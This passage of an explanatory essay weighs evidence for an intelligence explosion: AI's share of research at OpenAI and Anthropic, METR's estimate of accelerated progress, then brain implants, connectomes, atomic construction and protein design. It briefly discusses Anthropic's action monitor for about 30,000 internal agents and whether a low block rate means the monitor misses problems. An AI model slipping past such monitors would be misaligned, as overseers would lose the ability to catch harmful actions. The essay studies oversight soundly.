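| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000 times | 8 or 9 days |

An observer can learn only from the time between improvements. When there are many small improvements, there are many gaps to compare, so a trend stands out from the random variation fairly soon. With only a few large improvements, several short gaps in a row could easily be luck, and most of the explosion is over by the time luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

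Genewein and colleagues attribute past gains in software efficiency mainly to many small changes, which is encouraging. But real observers see new models and test scores, not every idea behind them, and they don't know the true starting rate. Burtsev adds that the extra growth is close to zero just after feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself, so test scores would look much as they did before. Fast progress could also come from spending more on chips, so it doesn't prove that feedback is self-sustaining.

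Even a correct alarm might come too late. In the version with doublings, people would have to start a twelve-month response while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months to be 95 per cent sure of completing it in time, but the starting value is already down to 4.5 months. If AI systems were doing all the research and these figures were right, people who waited for the alarm would have less than a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time.

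Companies could provide better evidence by measuring the feedback loop directly. Ord suggests that governments might require them to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training that rewards correct answers. A steady fall in these times would be a warning even if test scores looked normal, while a halt in the fall would be a reason to doubt any forecast of infinite growth.

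### A large but finite acceleration

All this seriously weakens the case for a literal singularity, because nobody has explained how a round of AI development could take almost no time. Good's argument can still hold, because it requires only that machines keep designing better machines. Vinge's can too, as long as the changes come too fast for people to follow.

A constant tenfold speed-up might be enough for that. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that software for training AI has become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, it would become 59,000 times more efficient in ten years. If research went ten times faster, that would take one year, and the trillionfold room for improvement would run out in about two and a half years. Safety research and government would have to keep up, and Ord doubts that they would speed up as much as AI development. Each new model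 would also be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of systems in between.

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, though he did not rule it out. Whether it comes close depends a great deal on how much of the work AI systems can take over, because each round has to wait for people to finish the steps that still need them.

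## How much AI research is now done by AI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, published detailed figures on how much of their research AI already does. The companies produced these figures themselves and chose what to measure.

### Tasks that AI completes alone

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

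OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed by having another AI system review real tasks that researchers gave them. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear and groups the rest by how long a person would probably have needed. In November, OpenAI reported that the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

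The rate varies widely by type of work. The table includes two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report.

| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 per cent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 per cent |
| Launching training runs | 35 per cent |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29 per cent |
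| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25 per cent |

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these choices may have changed. The doubling overstates the improvement if researchers have learned what agents are good at, but understates it if they now trust agents with harder work. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

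Anthropic rates AI's role in its research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* gives 1 per cent for March. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it had reached AL5.

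Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If the AI evaluator is too lenient, the index will overstate AI's share of the work. The rise from about 1 to 26 per cent is so large that it is probably real, but the index doesn't show whether AI leads the most important work or the work that is easiest to hand over.

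The share of code that AI writes is higher still. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines a day as they once had. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a count of lines ignores the quality of the code.

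### Ideas and whole projects

Research also requires deciding what is worth trying, and this high-level planning is still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produce. The company asked researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had come from. Those working on pretraining credited people with all of them.

Some of the same group said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but the idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a few people, and someone who has talked a problem through with an AI agent may not know who came up with an idea.

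Anthropic tested judgement more directly by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult moments from real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. A project contains many such choices, so even a modest error rate could lead it badly off course unless the agent notices its mistakes.

A stricter test is whether agents can produce a whole piece of research that experts accept. In what they call shadow evaluations, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not copy the answers from the published literature. The papers' original authors, who knew the problems well, judged the results and rejected both. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges may have preferred their own approaches,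 but the outcome fits OpenAI's finding that agents are much better at parts of research than at directing it.

### Why a share of tasks is not a speed-up

If AI does 46 per cent of the tasks, research does not necessarily go 46 per cent faster, or even any faster. Suppose a researcher has 100 hours of work and hands all of it to agents, whose own working time costs the researcher nothing. The researcher has to check everything, because failed work can look finished, and then has to redo whatever failed. If s is the share that succeeds and c is the time spent on checking, as a share of the original work, the speed-up is

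1 / (1 − s + c)

| Share that succeeds | Speed-up if checking takes no time | Speed-up if checking takes 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 23 per cent | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| 46 per cent | 1.85 | 1.27 |
| 79 per cent | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 per cent | no limit | 4 |

At March's success rate, a researcher who spent 25 hours on checking would have been slightly better off working alone. Real researchers delegate more selectively, so they should do better. But checking still takes substantial time. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work by OpenAI's agents that appears finished can still need substantial correction, and at Anthropic human code review became a bottleneck.

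Even if checking took no time, the steps that agents cannot do would eventually limit the speed of research. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

More activity does not prove faster progress either. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Some of the extra work may not matter much. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, some of it on tools that were merely nice to have.

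Researchers' own estimates vary widely. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the whole company's. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster.

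That result is now out of date. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate of the benefit was probably too low. A method designed to correct for overconfidence has therefore become hard to use.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. Taken literally, the second answer means that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, but this is a better question than asking people for a productivity multiple, because giving up colleagues is a real sacrifice and people probably think harder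 about it.

A gain in productivity also does not translate directly into faster AI progress, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic once estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is far too pessimistic, since a fourfold gain had already been reported and a fortyfold gain would do much more than double progress. The paper's own guess is that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Until someone measures this relationship, it is hard to infer much about an intelligence explosion from a figure such as "12 times as productive".

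### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Measuring the speed of progress itself avoids most of these difficulties. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and METR interviewed about 15 key staff.

METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR put the speed-up at around two for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own estimate was 1.7 before METR included the newest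 unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that the most obvious alternative cause, faster growth in training compute, did not occur. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times its old rate, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is compatible with the company's August risk report, which said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

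Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, the most important number, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which is a reasonable motive for withholding it.

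uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to verify, where AI improves fastest, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

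OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. On its internal version of the same index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, which starts in late 2024. The two periods overlap, so the comparison understates any acceleration, and the indexes may not match exactly. Still, the doubling at Anthropic may not apply to the whole industry.

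METR's report is the best evidence so far that Good's loop has begun, in the sense that AI systems are noticeably speeding up the development of better ones. A single doubling of the pace could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-time benefit from good coding agents. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident that it has found them all.

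### What companies could report

AI research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it, so waiting for full automation would be a poor way to detect the acceleration. METR (2026) thought Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked this possibility. It also found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

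Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures as an example. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses problems, so it is hard to interpret without tests of the monitor. During a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research.

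Research budgets and records of how researchers spend their time would also show where the bottlenecks are. If a company spends a growing share of its research budget on computing power instead of salaries, machines are probably replacing human labour. Time records would show whether researchers are moving from writing code to checking it, and whether review is keeping up with what the agents produce.

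OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would rather track the models than the research work. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8.

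Perplexity measures only pretraining, so it doesn't reflect anything developers add afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. It has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Scores also depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Perplexity is probably most useful for tracking one company's pretraining over time.

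For now, companies decide what to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the existing evidence is insufficient to forecast where automated AI research will lead. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

### How researchers read the evidence

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these figures existed. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI systems might one day improve themselves but disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies.

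A year later, some of the people in charge of building these systems were giving public warnings. Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-authored Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called on AI companies that same month to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. According to Clark, about 1,337 people at AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

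The insiders giving these warnings have unusually good information, but they also have an interest in AI seeming powerful. Their warnings carry more weight when outsiders who have seen the data agree, as METR broadly does. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

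Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes, projects from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This is possible, but it assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the work AI already leads. OpenAI's success rates, which range from 25 to 79 per cent, are a reason to doubt that.

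Ord doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, and Naam doubts that the usual tests reflect real research, but neither denies that AI is useful to researchers. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers thought that people still had better judgement than AI about which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. One practical difficulty is that computing power freed by restricting work on one model can be used to train others. In August, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but training on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

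## How far brains can be linked to machines and matter built atom by atom

AI may already be roughly doubling the pace of AI development. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines also needs fast progress in brain implants and very small machinery, and both have advanced much more slowly.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a device without going through the muscles or senses. When a neuron fires, the voltage in the fluid around it changes briefly, and a nearby electrode can detect the change. Each electrode picks up several neurons at once, and the signal weakens with distance (Musacchio, 2026, *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*). On a dense probe, one neuron shows up on several neighbouring electrodes, so software can compare the patterns to work out which neuron fired.

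To stimulate the brain, an electrode passes a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Doctors have long used this method to reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants similarly stimulate the auditory nerve, as NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy* describes. Stimulation is much less precise than recording because the current affects most neurons within range, and software can't separate them afterwards.

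### What implants can do now

The best evidence of everyday use comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns them into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

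Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job, and produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. In tests, the system got more than 99 per cent of words right when he voiced the sounds, at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5 per cent right when he mouthed them silently, at about 50 words a minute. At home, he rated only 53 per cent of sentences as exactly right before any correction, though most of the others were close.

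*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of the field, reports a record speed of 78 words a minute for communication through an implant, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. By comparison, the review gives speeds of 36 words a minute for typing on a phone and 160 for conversation. In Shanghai, a woman with ALS communicates in Mandarin through two wireless implants, one of which decodes the tones that distinguish many Chinese words. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports speeds of about 80 characters a minute for attempted speech and 110 for silent speech.

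Fewer than 200 people worldwide had such implants in September 2026, according to the Financial Times journalists بيل, بوت and كوكَسون in *تدفق الاستثمارات على شريحة «قراءة الأفكار»* (2026). By November, about 120 people in China had carried one for more than a month, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 participants in January. In March, China became the first country to approve the sale of a BCI that goes inside the skull. The device controls an inflatable glove that helps people with spinal injuries to grip, and doctors had written 12 prescriptions for it by November.

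These devices are for patients who have lost the ability to move or speak, and brain surgery is much harder to justify for a healthy person. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that studies are small and long-term monitoring is incomplete, and warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

### How long until implants reach a whole brain

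In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording gathered 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. They expected recordings of around 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio finds that this forecast has largely held, because researchers now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons in animals.

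Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years, but *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), on the neuroscience blog xcorr, cites Stevenson's updated estimate of six years and a later reanalysis that gives 4.5 to 5.6 years. A curve fitted in the same post, which allows progress to accelerate, gives a current doubling time of 3.6 years.

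Human implants have roughly followed the same trend. The first person in the BrainGate trial received 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first participant received 1,024 in 2024, which is a doubling every 5.9 years.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Starting from 1,000 in 2026, it would take 26.4 doublings to record from all of them.

| Doubling time | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
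| 7.4 years | 195 | 2221 |
| 6 years | 158 | 2184 |
| 4.5 years | 119 | 2145 |
| 3.6 years | 95 | 2121 |

Starting from 10,000 neurons instead would bring the first date forward by only 25 years. The accelerating curve is more favourable because its doubling time keeps falling. It reaches a million neurons in 2045, and if the trend continued, it would reach a whole human brain around 2070.

Microscopes that record neurons lighting up as they fire have improved faster, and the number of neurons they can record at once has doubled about every two years. A team led by Jeffrey Demas recorded a million neurons in a mouse this way in 2021. If that number kept doubling every two years, it would reach the 86 billion neurons of a human brain in about 2054. But researchers usually have to genetically alter the animal's neurons to make them glow, and the method works only near the brain's surface because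 brain tissue scatters light. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, thought that recording even a whole mouse brain was between two decades and a century away.

An electrode can pick out single neurons only if they are within about a tenth of a millimetre. Covering the human cortex, which holds less than a fifth of the brain's neurons, would therefore take about five million probes spaced 0.2 millimetres apart. A surgeon could not insert that many, so continuing the trend would require a different technology, such as Kurzweil's nanobots, which nobody has built.

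A useful link may need far fewer neurons, since Card and colleagues decoded speech almost perfectly using 256 electrodes. Urai and colleagues explain that this is possible because a few underlying patterns often account for most of the activity that matters to behaviour. The same fact limits what extra electrodes can add. In Stevenson and Kording's data, predictions of one neuron's firing from the others became more accurate only with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded.

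### Ten bits a second

A higher-bandwidth link might also be of little use if people have little to send through it. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion.

One example is a fast typist writing 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Solving a Rubik's cube gives a similar result. The Transmitter recounts that in 2023 Tommy Cherry solved one blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, a record at the time. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits, which Cherry processed at about five bits a second.

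The typist's arithmetic, at five letters a word, also puts implants on the same scale as ordinary ways of communicating.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Speech implant, everyday use at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, record with a small vocabulary | 78 | at most 6.5 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10.0 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13.3 |

By this measure, the best implants are within a factor of three of conversation. Closing that gap would be a huge gain for a paralysed person, but a healthy person can already talk, so an implant would have to beat speech to be worth having. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking suggestion that typing through a Neuralink device with a vast number of channels might end up about as fast as a phone call.

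Some neuroscientists think the estimate leaves too much out. Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The implant maker Paradromics calculates that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits a second. This is a good reason to build faster implants for controlling artificial limbs, but a weaker reason to expect faster thought, because most of those bits go into carrying out a decision the person has already made. Jiang makes this point about the cube, where choosing the next turn takes few bits and the fingers' many small adjustments only carry it out.

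The number also depends on how one counts. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second, three times the figure in the table, because they measured the predictability of syllables rather than letters. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Paradromics' chief executive, Angle, puts the limit at less than 50 bits a second across a wide range of tasks. So the estimate could be several times too low, but even a corrected figure would be far below the billions of bits a second that a machine can exchange.

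Jiang raises a more serious doubt. All the measurements come from people using their bodies, and nobody knows whether plans or meanings form faster inside the brain than a person can express them. If they do, an implant might capture them, but it would also pick up words the person was only reading or had considered and rejected. The user would have to confirm which ones to send, which takes time. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's device can transfer over 200 bits a second. The hardware therefore has spare capacity, but this result doesn't show that anyone can make choices at that speed.

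Kurzweil could object that 10 bits a second measures the brain's output, whereas he wanted to connect machines to neurons inside it. The brain's two halves exchange signals through about 200 million nerve fibres, and people make good use of this high-capacity link without being aware of it. This is the best reply to Zheng and Meister, but people with all these fibres still act at about 10 bits a second. The two halves also develop together, whereas an adult's implant would have to connect to a brain that has already developed, a difficulty that Vinge had foreseen.

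Sending skills into the brain looks harder still. Jiang's example is copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else. The pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles and sense of touch, which differ from the pianist's, so the learner would probably still need to practise.

### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the narrow link between brain and machine by running the entire mind on a computer. The first step is a wiring diagram, or connectome, that shows every neuron and its connections. Researchers cut preserved tissue into thousands of very thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. AI then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

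| Year | Tissue | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 302 | about 7,000 |
| 2023 | Brain of a fruit-fly larva | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| 2024 | Brain of an adult fruit fly | 139,255 | about 50 million |
| 2025 | A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | about 84,000 | 523 million |
| | Human brain, for comparison | 86 billion | about 100 trillion |

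The adult fly's diagram came from FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton, and the mouse tissue from the MICrONS project. Later in 2025 another team released a diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons. The largest complete diagram has therefore doubled in size about every 4.3 years on average since 1986. At that rate a human connectome would be complete in about 2107, but growth has been very uneven, with hardly any for decades and then a fiftyfold jump between 2023 and 2024.

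The mouse project mapped one cubic millimetre of brain, and a human brain is about 1.2 million times larger. Five microscopes took about six months to photograph that piece, so at the same rate they would need about 600,000 years to photograph a human brain. Finishing in ten years would take 60,000 sets of five microscopes, and the images would fill about two billion terabytes.

In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues made the connections between neurons visible with a light microscope, which costs much less than an electron microscope, by embedding brain tissue in a gel and swelling it to about 16 times its normal width. Coloured labels can also show which molecules are at each connection.

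Those molecules matter because a wiring diagram lacks much of the information an emulation needs. Researchers have had the worm's diagram for 40 years, but no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but gives only a rough indication of how strong each connection is. It also leaves out how each neuron responds to its inputs, how chemicals that spread between cells change that response, and how connections change when the animal learns.

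Even so, researchers can learn quite a lot from a brain's wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's brain in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they pass a threshold. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model activated the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of its predictions. The model does not learn, however, and its neurons are silent until someone activates them. An emulation of a particular person would have to get the strengths of the connections right, because they probably store much of that person's memory.

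The main obstacle to simulating a human brain is now the lack of data about the brain. Computers are less of a problem, since by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate the largest AI data centre is already fast enough to simulate the signals of every neuron in a human brain.

### Building with atoms

The argument from control over matter assumed that engineers would be able to arrange atoms as they liked. They can already do this with a few atoms at a time. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which ends in a single atom, to drag 35 xenon atoms into the shape of the company's initials. Those atoms sat loosely on very cold metal, but researchers have also moved atoms held by stronger bonds. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others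 back, by mechanical force alone.

By 2016 a team in Delft had arranged chlorine atoms on copper to store about 8,000 bits, including part of Feynman's 1959 lecture. Going from IBM's 35 atoms to 8,000 bits is a doubling roughly every 3.4 years, but from a very small starting point. A probe that placed one atom every second would need about 3,000 years to build something with as many atoms as a bacterium.

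In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing at the request of Congress in *A Matter of Size*. It found that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency the systems would achieve. It therefore recommended funding researchers who could test their theories with experiments. This verdict was fair and still mostly applies, because no one has built a general system in which to measure those things.

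Some of the best work since then has been on the tools. Researchers usually don't know the exact arrangement of atoms at a microscope's tip, which makes it hard to repeat a reaction. In *Inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy for atomically precise fabrication* (2025), Barrera and colleagues solve this by attaching designed molecules to a silicon surface. The molecules show the shape of the tip and can also react with it, and the team used them to remove hydrogen atoms from the tip repeatedly. This is close to the dry chemistry that Drexler proposed, and it makes Smalley's doubts harder to sustain. But it is only one reaction, and a factory would need many that worked millions of times in a row.

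The most advanced use of atom-by-atom construction so far is in quantum computing. Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, places phosphorus atoms in silicon with a precision of less than a nanometre. In late 2025 it reported a processor with 11 quantum bits. Such a device can be worth building slowly because it needs only a handful of atoms to do something valuable.

Chemists can make far larger numbers of precise objects by letting molecules assemble themselves. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of DNA into shapes about 100 nanometres across, including a smiley face, by adding some 200 short strands that each pinned two or more parts of the long strand together. Billions of copies form in a single drop of liquid. But the shapes are flexible, so each part's position is accurate to nanometres rather than to single atoms, and DNA is a poor material for most machines.

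### Designing proteins

Proteins are the only class of matter that is now fairly easy both to design and to build. Cells could always build them, so the difficulty, as Drexler noted in 1986, was designing them.

A common test of protein design is to create a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule on a virus. Before AI took over the field, typically fewer than one design in a hundred worked, often far fewer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can now do this work by reasoning and writing code. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets tested. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November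 2026).

At a success rate of 11 per cent, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90 per cent chance that at least one will bind, if success is equally likely for each. At one in a thousand, it would have to test about 2,300 designs for the same chance. Better design has removed the need for more than 99 per cent of those tests, and the argument from control over matter depends on this kind of reduction.

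A model built for general use can now do the work of a specialised one, though the result isn't a record. BindCraft, a specialised program that Martin Pacesa and colleagues described in 2025, succeeded with between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs, depending on the target.

Binding is also one of the easier functions to design into a protein. Enzymes have to guide a reaction through several steps, and in 2025 Anna Lauko and colleagues designed some that do, though they were much slower than the best natural ones. A superhuman brain would be far harder to design than either kind of protein. Proteins also mostly work in water, within the limits that Smalley accepted, so this progress is real but covers only a small part of what Drexler had in mind. Protein designers also had an enormous advantage because AI could learn from the natural protein structures that biologists had spent decades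 collecting, and there is no comparable collection of working dry machines.

### The pace compared with AI

The table sets these trends beside some of the rates of progress in AI.

| What is growing | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | 4.5 to 7.4 years |
| Neurons in the largest complete wiring diagram, 1986 to 2025 | 4.3 years |
| Atoms placed one by one in a single structure, 1989 to 2016 | 3.4 years |
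| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 21 months |
| Total AI computing capacity | 7 months |
| Length of the tasks AI agents can do half the time | 3.6 months |

The technologies that would join people to machines double over years, while AI doubles over months. A doubling means something different in each row, and the figures for wiring diagrams and atoms each compare only a first and a last record, but the gap is too wide for these differences to matter much. The joining technologies also have further to go. Recording from a whole human brain is 26 doublings away, while AI agents already do some tasks that take a skilled person a week.

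To record a whole brain by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, the number of recorded neurons would have to double every eight or nine months, about ten times as fast as Stevenson and Kording found. If a million neurons were enough for a merger, recordings would reach that number by about 2070 with a doubling time of 4.5 years, or 2100 with one of 7.4 years, and only the accelerating curve would reach it by 2045.

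AI could speed all this up. It already decodes the signals from implants, traces neurons in wiring diagrams and designs proteins. It could make neuroscience ten times as fast, but some of the work would be hard to hurry, since patients need time to recover from surgery and regulators want years of safe use. AI capable of this tenfold speedup would probably already be better than people at much of research. People would then merge with machines after machines had surpassed them in the work that matters most to Good's argument.

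People could still merge first if AI stalled for several decades while implants kept improving, or if someone found, without help from advanced AI, a much better way to reach neurons. No current trend points to either.

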